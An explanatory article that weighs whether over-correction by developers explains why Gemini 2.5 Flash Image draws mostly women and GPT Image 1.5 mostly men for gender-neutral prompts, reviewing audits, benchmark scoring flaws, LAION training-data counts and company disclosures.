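# Does over-correction explain why image models skew towards opposite genders?

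## How an image model comes to draw a man or a woman

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. People often write neutral prompts, which ask for a person without stating a gender, such as "a doctor" or "a person reading a book". The person in the picture will still usually look like a man or a woman. Over many pictures, some models produce mostly men and others mostly women. A 2026 comparison of two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, found that they skewed towards opposite genders when given the same prompts.

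One proposed explanation is that developers of the female-leaning generators over-corrected for an older male bias, while the male-leaning generators simply reflect web data, meaning pairs of images and captions that developers gathered from the internet with little selection. This is plausible, but it is easy to assert without evidence because a finished picture doesn't show which stage determined its subject's gender.

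### From noise to a figure

Most current image models work by diffusion or a close relative of it. During training, a developer adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to remove the noise with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it over a few dozen steps. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program combines them:

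prediction used = prediction without prompt + λ × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The number λ is the guidance scale. Values above 1 exaggerate whatever distinguishes pictures that match the prompt from pictures in general. If most training pictures captioned "electrician" show men, being male is one of those distinguishing features, so guidance can make the share of men higher in the outputs than in the training data. The starting noise differs each time, so one prompt produces many different people, and the share of women has to be measured over a large batch of pictures.

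Image models fix gender early in the generation process. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, studied four downloadable models and found that the rough layout was in place after the first 10 to 20% of steps. They then used a prompt for one gender in the early steps and switched to the other gender for the rest. In three of the four models, the second gender appeared in only 50 to 81% of the pictures. When they used a neutral prompt in the early steps instead, the gender requested afterwards failed to appear in roughly one picture in ten. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to a default person that the model draws when the prompt leaves gender open, which is the default that studies of neutral prompts measure.

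### Where the share of women can change

The default person results from many decisions, most of which had nothing to do with gender balance.

An image model's tendency to draw a man or a woman starts with its training data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, 2025) labelled nearly 200 million figures in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image and caption pairs from the web. About 42% of the figures looked male and 35% female; the classifier could not assign one gender to the rest. Developers then often select pictures for their visual appeal. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, 2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores pictures for beauty and helped to select the training data of early Stable Diffusion models. Among pictures with high scores, captions that mention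 women turned up more often than chance would predict, and captions that mention men less often. So a filter can favour pictures of women in a male-leaning collection even though nobody designed it with diversity in mind.

Developers also use a classifier, the safety filter, to remove sexual and violent pictures. Where the data show women in sexual contexts more often than men, this filter removes more pictures of women. OpenAI found this problem in DALL·E 2, its 2022 image model, and responded with reweighting, which makes some of the remaining pictures count for more. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* gives the example of a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs, from which a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Cats then make up two thirds of what remains, and counting every dog picture twice restores the even split. Reweighting only restores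 the proportions of the unfiltered data, though, so a collection that leaned male before filtering will still lean male afterwards. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the filter, partly to reduce a bias against generating women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

Captions matter as much as pictures, because a model learns what "doctor" looks like from the images whose captions contain the word. LAION's captions are the alternative text that web pages attach to images. That text describes the whole image, but only 17% of the images that Girrbach and colleagues labelled show men and women together, so a word can easily become associated with one gender. Taylor and colleagues suggest that captions may seldom mention that a person is white, because white is treated as the default. If the same holds for men in a given trade, so that captions read "woman electrician" for women and "electrician"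 for men, then a neutral prompt will produce men even if the dataset has many women in it. A developer can change this association by replacing web captions with machine-written ones, without changing the images.

Pretraining, the long first round of training on all this material, pulls the model's outputs towards the proportions in the data, but the two don't match exactly. Researchers call it bias amplification when the outputs are more skewed than the training data.

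Many developers then tune the model using a reward model, a second network that predicts which pictures people would prefer. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) used one of these, HPSv2.1, to steer 300 pictures of faces by adjusting the starting noise. Most faces kept their perceived gender, but 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. The reward models they tested mostly gave higher scores to attractive faces, and optimising for the score made faces younger and more feminine. They saw a similar drift when they tuned a model's weights instead of the starting noise, though neither method was meant to represent women better.

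Other reward models shift gender the opposite way, from women to men. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the same noise-adjusting method to neutral prompts about occupations, starting from pictures of people whose race and gender they had chosen. Optimising for the reward model ImageReward turned more than 39% of the female figures male. Optimising for CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, turned more than 26% of them male. Preference tuning can therefore shift gender either way, depending on the reward model and the prompts. A count such as 61 to 3 also depends on how many men there were to change.

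Diversity tuning differs from all of this in its purpose, which is to vary the people a model depicts. The term covers any change a developer makes to the model or its instructions with that aim. Developers can retrain part of the model, edit its weights directly, steer the sampling steps or add an instruction to the prompt.

In commercial products, a language model may also expand the user's request before the image model receives it. If this prompt rewriting turns "a surgeon" into "a woman surgeon in blue scrubs", it sets the gender before the image model begins removing noise. The rewriting may be meant to increase diversity or only to add detail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that develops a basic prompt into a researched image. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) found that DALL-E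 favoured women and suggested OpenAI's changes to their prompts as a possible cause. Rewriting is a plausible cause, but confirming it would require a run with the rewriter switched off.

Finally, a product may withhold finished pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the request before generation and on the picture afterwards. Suppose a model draws equal numbers of men and women, and the checker blocks 10% of the pictures of women and 2% of those of men. About 48% of the pictures that users see would then be of women. OpenAI reports no gender shares for these checks, so it is unknown whether they skew the results in this way.

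### Skew against what?

A gender skew is a difference between the share of women or men in a model's outputs and a stated baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse its direction. For example, a model that draws women 20% of the time for "an electrician" has a male skew of 30 percentage points relative to equal shares. But women make up 2.9% of US electricians, according to the labour statistics that Chakraborty and colleagues use, so the same model has a female skew of about 17 points relative to the workforce. If women make up 20% of the electricians in its training pictures, it has no skew relative to that data.

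Researchers use all three standards. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, treat equal shares as fair. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BIGbench*, compare occupations with US labour statistics and most other prompts with world population figures. Girrbach and colleagues compare models with web data. Sometimes the choice makes no difference. About 3% of the judges drawn by Stable Diffusion v1.5 were women, compared with 34% of US judges, so the model underrepresents women by both the workforce and equal-shares standards.

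For "a person", the baselines are close. Women are about 45% of the LAION-400M figures that the classifier gave a single gender, and 47.1% of the US workforce in the data that Abdel Magid and colleagues use. A generator that draws 80% women for "a person" is skewed by any of these baselines. For single occupations the baselines diverge, so a claim about skew means little unless the author says which baseline it uses.

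The training-data baseline matters most for the question of over-correction because it shows whether anything after data collection changed the share. It is also the hardest to obtain. OpenAI describes the data behind ChatGPT Images 2.5 only broadly, as material from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers.

### What over-correction requires

Over-correction is an intervention meant to reduce a skew that carries the output past its target to a skew the other way. Let p0 be the share of women before the intervention, p1 the share after it, and t the target. Over-correction then requires that p0 and p1 lie on opposite sides of t, or in symbols

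(p0 − t) × (p1 − t) < 0,

and that the intervention caused the change from p0 to p1.

| p0 | p1 | t | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 50% | The correction falls short |
| 20% | 70% | 50% | Over-correction, if the intervention caused the change |
| 60% | 70% | 50% | An existing female skew grew |
| 1% | 20% | 50% | The correction falls short |
| 1% | 20% | 2.9% | Over-correction, if the intervention caused the change |

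The last two rows could describe the same model's images of electricians. A critic who compares the images with the workforce will see an overshoot, while a developer who aimed for equal shares will see an incomplete correction. The definition uses the developer's target, so an outsider who doesn't know it has to state an assumed one.

A female skew in p1 alone does not show over-correction. A generator that draws 70% women may have drawn 20% before anyone corrected it, or it may have drawn 70% all along because of its captions, its aesthetic filter or its reward model. Developers usually do not publish p0, and the public sees only the finished product.

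Identifying the cause of a skew is a separate problem. A new release may change the data, filters, captions and tuning together, so the difference between last year's model and this year's cannot be attributed to any one of them. Running the same model with and without the intervention isolates its effect. Even a well-meant correction can overshoot on some prompts and fall short on others, for instance when a developer applies the same push towards women to every job, including those the model already drew mostly as women.

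### Reading gender from a picture

All of these shares are based on perceived gender, the gender that a human rater or a classifier assigns to a pictured figure. Researchers write neutral prompts, generate a batch of pictures for each, and count how many figures appear to be men or women. Luo and colleagues use a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to identify the sex of the most prominent person. If the answer is "unknown", they ask again, and if it stays "unknown", they drop the picture. *BiasIG* (2026), a more recent benchmark, uses a similar method. Luo and colleagues checked five off-the-shelf classifiers against human raters and found that they identified sex correctly in 87.2% to 100% of cases.

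A gender detector with high accuracy can still give a poor estimate of a model's bias. Lyu and colleagues generated 6,000 pictures with three open models, each of which drew 20 pictures for each of 100 prompts. Two people labelled all the pictures, but could not assign a gender in 12.48% of them, because the picture showed no face, several people or nobody. Lyu and colleagues then ran seven automatic detectors on the same pictures. To score a model's bias, they divided the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women for each prompt by the total, then averaged the results over all prompts. The model Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 scored 0.631 by the human labels. It scored 0.801 by the detector CLIP-Prob, an overestimate of 26.95%, which moved it from the least biased of the three models to the second most biased.

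CLIP-Prob correctly classified 98.2% of the pictures it kept, but it discarded 80.9% of the clear ones as too uncertain, which left three or four pictures for a typical prompt. Small batches tend to look lopsided by chance. On this score, a perfectly balanced generator averages about 0.18 with 20 pictures per prompt and about 0.38 with four, so part of the overestimate probably comes from having so few pictures. The score also gives a 1 both to a generator that draws only women and to one that draws only men, so comparing models that skew in opposite directions requires the share of women.

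All seven detectors recognised men more reliably than women. Face++, a commercial service, recognised 98.1% of men and 77.1% of women. At those rates, a batch with equal numbers of men and women would be classified as 39% women, and a batch that is 80% women would be classified as 62% women. Such errors make a male skew look larger and a female skew look smaller, so they are a poor explanation for a large female skew in a published audit.

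## Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5: opposite results from the same prompts

When a prompt leaves gender open, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (nicknamed Nano Banana) draws mostly women, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 draws mostly men. Balestri (2026) measured this difference in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, an audit of the versions available on 28 January 2026, and proposed over-correction as a possible reason.

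The audit used four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Balestri added the word "photorealistic" to each to get lifelike faces, then ran each prompt 400 times on each model, producing 1,600 pictures per model. Balestri used both models through their APIs, set only the picture size and kept every picture. DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis program, found a face in every picture and assigned it a perceived gender, a race and an age. If a picture showed several faces, only the largest counted.

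Gemini drew 93.7% women, and GPT Image 1.5 drew 70.6% men.

| Prompt | Gemini: women | Gemini: men | GPT: women | GPT: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5% | 13.5% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| an individual | 89.8% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 92.0% |
| a person | 99.0% | 1.0% | 36.2% | 63.7% |
| someone | 99.5% | 0.5% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 6.3% | 29.4% | 70.6% |

Chance does not explain these gaps, because with 400 pictures per prompt it moves a share by about five percentage points at most. Classifier error does not explain them either. If half of Gemini's figures really looked male, DeepFace would have had to label at least 87% of those men as women, while labelling 397 of GPT's 400 human beings as men.

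The overall figure for GPT is less reliable than the one for Gemini because it depends on which phrases Balestri chose. GPT almost never drew women when prompted with "a human being" but skewed female when prompted with "someone", so an audit that used only "someone" would have found that the two products differed only in degree.

The added word "photorealistic" may also have affected the results. People who caption ordinary photographs have little reason to call them photorealistic, and the word is more often used for renderings and digital paintings. If those images show one gender more often, the word could shift the results, possibly by different amounts in the two models. Balestri did not test the prompts without it.

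### The conjecture and the study's own data

The paper's discussion covers the over-correction explanation in one sentence. Balestri writes that Gemini's female skew may come from "deliberate 'safety' or 'diversity' alignment interventions" that were meant to counteract an older male bias but overshot. GPT's male skew may come from "a closer adherence to the uncurated internet scrapings in its training set".

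The study did not test either half of the sentence, which remains a hypothesis. Balestri treated both models as black boxes and said at the outset that the audit would not infer what their developers intended. The audit gives the share of women in the final output (p1) but not the share before any intervention (p0), and it offers no evidence that an intervention on gender took place. Its other measurements help somewhat in assessing the hypothesis.

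Of these results, race fits the over-correction explanation of Gemini least well. DeepFace labelled 95.9% of Gemini's figures white, 2.6% Latino and 1.4% Middle Eastern. It found no Black or Asian faces in 1,600 pictures. If Gemini drew a Black or Asian person in one in 400 pictures on average, the chance of finding none in 1,600 would be only about 2%. GPT Image 1.5, supposedly the uncorrected model, produced 38 Black and 6 Asian faces. A developer who tuned a model to vary the people it depicts would normally want variety in race as well as gender, so Gemini's results are hard to reconcile with broad diversity tuning.

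Tuning on gender alone remains possible. The race labels are also somewhat doubtful, since Balestri's separate measurements of skin colour point a different way. On the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types from pale to dark, 71% of Gemini's pictures for "a person" fell into the third or fourth type, against under 6% of GPT's. Balestri attributes part of the difference to blush and warm-toned makeup on the women. DeepFace may also have labelled some figures white whom a human rater would have classified differently. The 95.9% figure could therefore be too high, though a classifier would have to perform very badly to miss every Black and Asian face.

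Gemini's skew is also so large that some corrections could hardly produce it. If an uncorrected Gemini would draw women for "a person" 36% of the time, as GPT does, a prompt rewriter would have to write "woman" into about 98% of the requests to reach 99%. A rewriter told to vary gender would write "man" into many of them. An overshoot this large would need either a very clumsy instruction or a change to the model's weights, since training can narrow a model's output to one type of picture that scores well.

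Preference tuning can also cause that kind of collapse, even when diversity isn't a goal. When Mannering and colleagues optimised pictures of faces for a reward model's score, the faces became younger and more feminine. Gemini's output only partly fits this pattern. Its figures were young, with a mean estimated age of 26.5 against 31.7 for GPT's, but the youngest came from "a human being" (24.1 on average) and "an individual" (25.3), the two prompts that gave it the most men. Youth and femininity therefore did not rise together within Gemini's own pictures. The audit cannot establish whether preference tuning or gender tuning was the cause.

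The results for "someone" are hard to reconcile with the GPT half of the conjecture. If the model had a single male default learned from male-dominated web pictures, all four phrases should produce mostly men. But the share of men fell from 99.2% with another vague phrase to 27.5% with "someone". Balestri interprets this as a sign that the word has female associations inside the model.

Web data could still be the source of those associations. Captions that contain "human being" may accompany pictures of men, and captions that contain "someone" pictures of women. This explanation differs from the one in the quoted sentence because it depends on how people use particular words, so a model with no correction could skew male on one neutral prompt and female on the next. The overall gender balance of web pictures could not explain GPT's results. Women were about 45% of the clearly gendered figures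 in LAION-400M, but GPT drew them 0.8% of the time for "a human being", so something else, such as word associations or amplification, must have made the share that low.

Both models also drew the most men for "a human being", followed by "an individual", "a person" and "someone". Gemini drew 54 men for the first phrase and 2 for the last, though Balestri describes the effect of wording on Gemini as negligible. Two unrelated rankings of four items would match one time in 24, so the shared order may be luck. If it isn't, the models probably learned similar associations for these words, and something else shifts Gemini towards women on all four. That could be gender tuning, a reward model that scores female faces higher, or a different method of captioning the training pictures.

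### Fifteen female surgeons

Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues also use the word "over-correction" for a Gemini model in *T2I-BiasBench* (April 2026). They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with three open-weight models: Stable Diffusion v1.5 and two compact ones, BK-SDM Base and Koala Lightning. Three of their five prompts involve people. To assign a gender, they had a language model describe each picture, then searched the description for male and female words. They identify that language model as ChatGPT-5 in their methods section but as Gemini in their limitations section, which would mean Gemini was used to judge its own pictures.

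Gemini drew women in all 15 of its pictures for the prompt "a doctor performing surgery in a hospital". The public T2I-BiasBench dashboard labels this result "Safety over-correction" and attributes it to safety training actively correcting the male-doctor stereotype.

The paper is only slightly more restrained. In the caption of their gender chart, Jaiswal and colleagues describe Gemini as over-correcting to full female dominance. In the running text, they call the same result counter-stereotyping, which describes the direction of the skew without giving a cause. Throughout, they treat Gemini as the model that its developer has aligned, meaning that it has had further training on human ratings and safety rules. But they never compare Gemini with a version that lacks this training. The comparison models also differ from Gemini in size, training data and captions, so the design doesn't isolate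 the effect of the safety training.

The sample is also small. If each picture is an independent draw, 15 women out of 15 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 100% for the true share of women. That is enough to show that the model skews female for this prompt, but not to tell whether it draws surgeons as women 80% of the time or every time.

The open-weight models also don't show how often an uncorrected Gemini would have drawn men in surgery pictures. Nobody describes these models as over-corrected, yet their results vary widely. Koala Lightning drew men in 91% of its surgery pictures, BK-SDM in 57% and Stable Diffusion v1.5 in only 24%, though surgical masks and gowns hid the person's gender in another 42% of Stable Diffusion's pictures.

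Another prompt in the same test further undermines the label. Asked for "a fashion magazine cover featuring the most beautiful person in the world", Gemini again drew 15 women out of 15, but the T2I-BiasBench dashboard labels this result "No gender bias". The counts are the same, and the labels differ because the project's team expected results to follow stereotypes, which female surgeons contradict and female cover stars match. Both results could come from a general lean towards women, or from gender tuning on occupations combined with ordinary web associations on fashion covers.

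The cover pictures also complicate the argument from race. Of the 15 women pictured, five were white, five Black, three Latina and two Asian. Balestri found no Black faces in 1,600 pictures, a large difference even allowing for the small sample here. The two teams used different prompts and labelling methods, and they may also have accessed the image model differently, since Jaiswal and colleagues name theirs only as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Still, Gemini may leave out Black and Asian faces when given bare prompts such as "a person", as in Balestri's audit, but not in everything it draws. That makes it more plausible that diversity tuning acts on only some requests.

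### Why the parity score cannot show direction

The scores in *T2I-BiasBench* add nothing to the case for over-correction. Like the score that Lyu and colleagues used, its basic measure of gender balance ignores direction:

parity difference = |share of women − share of men|.

For surgeons, Gemini gets |1.00 − 0| = 1.00 and Koala gets |0.06 − 0.91| = 0.85. Without the vertical bars, Gemini would score +1.00 and Koala −0.85, which would show that they skew in opposite directions. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend a signed version. Another remedy suggested on the T2I-BiasBench dashboard, |share of men − 0.5|, also hides the direction of the skew.

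Since parity could not settle the direction, the project relied on a second number. Gemini's bias amplification score for surgeons is 0.00, and the dashboard presents this as confirmation that the model corrects the stereotype. The formula adds up the distance of each gender's share from an equal split:

bias amplification = Σ |share of each category − 1/k|,

where k is the number of categories. Koala's score of 1.15 uses three categories, for men, women and unclear cases. With the same three, Gemini would score |1 − 1/3| + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.33, the highest value possible. The published zero arises because the calculation counted only the one category that appeared, which makes k equal to 1 and the distance |1 − 1| equal to 0. The formula also contains no information about any model's training data, so despite its name it cannot show whether a model amplified anything.

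Still, a Gemini model drew only women for a job that many people associate with men. This small observation is compatible with over-correction, but it has the same gap as Balestri's audit, since nobody outside Google knows what the model drew before its tuning.

### Thirteen models on the same 75 prompts

A wider comparison helps show how unusual the two products are. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) ran 13 commercial generators on a benchmark built by the testing company Aymara. The prompts described a person at work without stating a gender. Of the 75 jobs, 25 were stereotypically male, 25 stereotypically female and 25 neither. Each model drew one picture per prompt between 7 July and 1 August 2025, giving 965 pictures after ten refusals. An automated judge decided whether the person was a man. It agreed with a human rater on 135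 of 140 pictures, and most disagreements involved figures whose gender was unclear.

| Model (developer) | Men, all jobs | Male-typed jobs | Female-typed jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recraft V3 (Recraft) | 73.3% | 100% | 24% | 96% |
| Wan 2.2 Flash (Alibaba) | 70.7% | 100% | 32% | 80% |
| FLUX1.1 pro (Black Forest Labs) | 69.3% | 100% | 28% | 80% |
| FLUX1.1 pro Ultra (Black Forest Labs) | 69.3% | 100% | 28% | 80% |
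| Grok-2 (xAI) | 69.3% | 100% | 24% | 84% |
| Wan 2.2 Plus (Alibaba) | 68.0% | 92% | 24% | 88% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 66.7% | 96% | 16% | 88% |
| Imagen 4 Fast (Google) | 57.3% | 88% | 24% | 60% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 52.0% | 96% | 16% | 44% |
| Imagen 4 Ultra (Google) | 52.0% | 96% | 16% | 44% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 48.6% | 64% | 37.5% | 44% |
| Titan Image Generator v2 (Amazon) | 48.5% | 75% | 20% | 60% |
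| Gen-4 (Runway) | 46.7% | 96% | 4% | 40% |

No model in the table produced a share of women close to Gemini's 93.7%. Gen-4 had the lowest share of men, 46.7%, which is consistent with an even split because a sample of 75 pictures has a margin of error of about 11 points. Contreras finished testing before Gemini 2.5 Flash Image could be included, so the only Google model in the audit is Imagen 4, which belongs to a separate line of models.

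Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 were made with different data and methods, but they gave identical results on the stereotyped jobs, with 96% men in the male-typed ones and 16% in the female-typed ones. They differed only on the jobs without a strong gender stereotype, where Imagen 4 produced 11 men in 25 pictures and GPT Image 1 produced 22.

This pattern does not look like over-correction at Google. A uniform push towards women would have put more of them into stereotypically male jobs, but only one in 25 of the figures Imagen 4 drew for those jobs was not a man. For jobs without a strong stereotype, Imagen 4 drew 44% men, close to the average of about 50% in the US workforce statistics that Contreras collected for those occupations. That baseline is approximate, because Contreras used four language models to look up the statistics and took the median of their answers. OpenAI's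 88% needs explaining because it is far above the baseline.

The overall shares can mislead, however. Gen-4 drew men in 96% of the pictures for male-typed jobs and 4% of those for female-typed jobs, but these strong stereotypes cancelled out, so its overall share of 46.7% men is one of the most balanced. Refusals also distort the total for Titan Image Generator v2, which declined nine of the male-typed prompts, mostly those about authority figures. If it had answered them at the same rate as the rest, its overall share of men would have been about 52% instead of 48.5%.

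Nova Canvas is the only model whose male-typed and female-typed jobs did not differ significantly. Contreras takes this as evidence that developers can reduce bias, and suggests that the most likely method is a safeguard that rewrites prompts or filters finished pictures. Like Balestri with Gemini, Contreras is using the model's output to guess at an intervention that nobody observed. Contreras concludes that Amazon succeeded and Balestri that Google overshot because Nova Canvas produced nearly equal shares and Gemini went far past them.

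### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI has published gender shares for one recent image model, 4o image generation, which it launched in ChatGPT in March 2025. The figures appear in *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI's public account of the model's risks and tests. Unlike the diffusion models described earlier, this model is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture in sequence, with each part depending on the parts before it. OpenAI later listed it as version 1.0 in the series that includes ChatGPT Images 1.5 and 2.0, so it is the direct predecessor of the model that Balestri audited.

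OpenAI ran an automated evaluation on prompts that leave gender open, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". The new model drew 79% men and 21% women. DALL·E 3, its predecessor, drew 86% men and 14% women on the same prompts. For groups, such as three construction workers, the new model drew 56% men and 44% women.

OpenAI also generated 20 images for each prompt and counted the prompts that gave more than one gender. For individuals, 46% of the prompts did, up from 35% for DALL·E 3. The other 54% produced 20 images of the same gender. The average entropy was 0.27, on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same gender, to 1, when the genders are equal. If every prompt had given 79% men, it would have been 0.74. The model therefore mostly produced one gender for each prompt, usually men. Balestri's results for GPT Image 1.5 show a similar pattern, with 99.2% men for one phrase and a female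 majority for another.

These disclosures weaken the idea that OpenAI left web data alone. By March 2025 the company had measured the male skew and described it as a challenge. It planned to add more diverse examples to the model's post-training, the tuning done after initial training, and to measure progress by more mixed results per prompt and higher entropy. Entropy is highest at equal shares, so equal shares are the closest thing to a stated target, although OpenAI also says that its data imply no single correct balance. It has not reported whether it carried out the plan before releasing GPT Image 1.5. If it did, the correction fell short, and if not, the male skew may come from the original training. But the data for that training was curated too, and OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes rigorous filtering.

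OpenAI found that 67% of the individuals drawn by 4o image generation were white and 19% Black, while Balestri found 96.9% white and 2.4% Black for its successor. Changes in tuning may explain some of the difference, but so may the methods. OpenAI's prompts included occupations and moods, it used a different classifier, and it tested the model inside a product where a chat model handles the request first. For the same reasons, the drop from 79% men in OpenAI's evaluation to 70.6% in Balestri's is not evidence that a correction worked.

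OpenAI's later system cards, for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026), contain no demographic evaluation. They concentrate on prohibited content and on biological and cyber risks. The 2.5 card reports safety results by category, including sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. These results would not show whether a model draws only men for "a human being", because a picture of a man does not break a rule by itself.

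Google's side of the comparison is harder to document. The AI Track's *Google Launches Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for Advanced Editing and Generation* reports that Google DeepMind emphasised data filtering, labelling and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, to reduce harmful or biased outputs. For a later model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* says that evaluations and red teaming helped to improve it. These statements are consistent with the conjecture but too general to support it. Data filtering can raise the share of women, but it can also lower it, as OpenAI found with DALL·E 2, and neither statement shows which pictures changed or by how much.

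Google withdrew a Gemini image feature in 2024 after a diversity correction went wrong. That is a reason to suspect over-correction in the 2025 model, but the episode could equally have made Google more cautious about such corrections. Google could test the conjecture by measuring the share of women that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew before and after each stage of its tuning.

Both companies have since moved on to newer models, and the evidence about those is anecdotal. Google had introduced a more advanced image model in November 2025, two months before the date of Balestri's test (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card*, 2025). For OpenAI, the blogger elmerdata, in *Create a group*, asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for pictures of groups and got four men and four women for American college students, and the same split for Chinese and Latvian groups. A few pictures cannot establish a rate,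 and groups are a poor guide to single figures, because OpenAI's own 2025 results from a single model were fairly close to even for groups but strongly male for individuals. Someone would have to run Balestri's four prompts again on the current versions to find out whether the two companies' results are still opposite.

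## Stable Diffusion and LAION: what web data predicts

OpenAI and Google do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the gender balance in GPT Image 1.5's images is close to that in its data. They can check this for early versions of Stable Diffusion, because those were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images. Several teams have counted the men and women in LAION and in the model's images. Nobody describes these versions as over-corrected, so they give a fair idea of the skew that web data produces without a correction.

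### Who appears in LAION

The organisation LAION gathered its images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It kept pairs in which the caption matched the picture and dropped duplicates and low-quality entries, which left a large but uneven sample of the web. In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) found stock photos among the LAION-5B images they examined and warn that the dataset reflects neither reality nor the internet as a whole.

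The most thorough count covers LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection. Girrbach and colleagues ran a person detector over the 376 million image-text pairs they could still download and found 277 million figures. They kept the 200 million that were at least 30 pixels wide and high, because gender labels are unreliable for smaller figures. To label these, they had three vision-language models sort three million figures into male, female, mixed and unclear, then trained a smaller classifier on 100,000 figures for which the models mostly agreed. In a check on 648 images, the classifier and two human annotators never disagreed over whether a figure was male or female, only over figures that one side labelled mixed or unclear.

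The larger share of male than female people in LAION-400M, 42% against 35%, is therefore unlikely to be a labelling error. Girrbach and colleagues also applied their classifier to CC12M, a separate web collection of 12 million image-text pairs, and found a similar composition.

This is a mild skew, and the balance varies a lot with context. Girrbach and colleagues had a language model describe each figure, then looked for the topics most distinctive of each group. These included beauty pageants, pregnancy and weddings for white women, and ice hockey, motor racing and management for white men.

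LAION probably also over-represents women in sexualised pictures, though the evidence is indirect. When Girrbach and colleagues ran a hate-speech detector on the captions, it gave high scores more often to captions of pictures of women, and many of the high-scoring captions were sexual or otherwise unsafe for work. However, its makers trained it to find hatred of women and immigrants, which would raise the scores for women anyway. Girrbach and colleagues also summarise a 2023 study by Wolfe and colleagues, who found that CLIP models trained on web data linked photos of professional women to sexual descriptions more strongly than they did photos of professional men. Neither result is a count of sexual pictures by gender, so it is unclear how far a safety filter would lower the share of women in LAION.

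Friedrich and colleagues searched LAION-5B for pictures that resembled occupation prompts such as "a photo of the face of a firefighter". They collected 1.83 million pictures for about 150 occupations and used a face classifier to assign gender. Women were less common in science and engineering, and more common in the arts and caregiving. 86 occupations leaned male and 64 leaned female.

Friedrich and colleagues then gave the same prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its pictures were more skewed than the data for 56% of the occupations, within four percentage points of the data for 22%, and closer to an even split for the remaining 22%. The typical female-leaning occupation moved further towards women, and the typical male-leaning one further towards men. For "aide", the model's pictures leaned towards the opposite gender from the data. These comparisons depend on CLIP, the tool used to search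 the data, which has gender associations of its own and may have returned too many stereotypical pictures.

### How much skew the model adds

A model learns by fitting its training data, so it is puzzling when it exaggerates the skew in that data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) investigates why this happens.

They wrote four neutral prompts for each of 62 occupations. For dentists, these were "a photo of the face of a dentist", "a portrait photo of a dentist", "a photo of a dentist smiling" and "a photo of a dentist at work". They generated 500 pictures per prompt and occupation with Stable Diffusion 1.4. For comparison with the training data, they sampled 500 LAION images per occupation whose captions contained its name. They counted only generated and training pictures with a single face whose gender CLIP could predict with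 at least 90% confidence. Seven people checked 200 of the pictures, and CLIP agreed with the majority for 98% of them.

The measure of amplification compares each side's distance from an even split:

amplification = |share of women in outputs − 50%| − |share of women in training pictures − 50%|

Amplification measures how much further the share of women is from 50% in the generated pictures than in the training pictures, so a stronger skew towards either gender counts. Women made up 88.8% of the nurses in the training pictures and 100% of those in the generated pictures, an amplification of 50 − 38.8 = 11.2 points. For technicians, the share of women fell from 31.2% to 0.6% with the "face" prompt, an amplification of 49.4 − 18.8 = 30.6 points.

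The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points. Seshadri and colleagues suspected that much of this came from how they had chosen the captions, so they repeated the comparison with captions more like the prompts.

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| The same captions, minus those that reveal gender | 8.66 |
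| The 500 captions closest to each prompt | 6.76 |
| The closest captions, minus those that reveal gender | 4.35 |

In the sample, 59.5% of captions indicated gender through first names or words such as "woman" and "his". These cues appeared unevenly, in captions for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. A neutral prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic" resembles the captions that leave gender out, and the pictures with those captions show a higher proportion of men than the full set does.

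In one example from Seshadri and colleagues, women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of the engineers in the model's outputs. In the training pictures, women are 40% of the engineers when the caption reveals gender and 10% when it does not. The prompt does not reveal gender either, so the pictures with captions most like it are the second group, and the model does not amplify the imbalance in that group.

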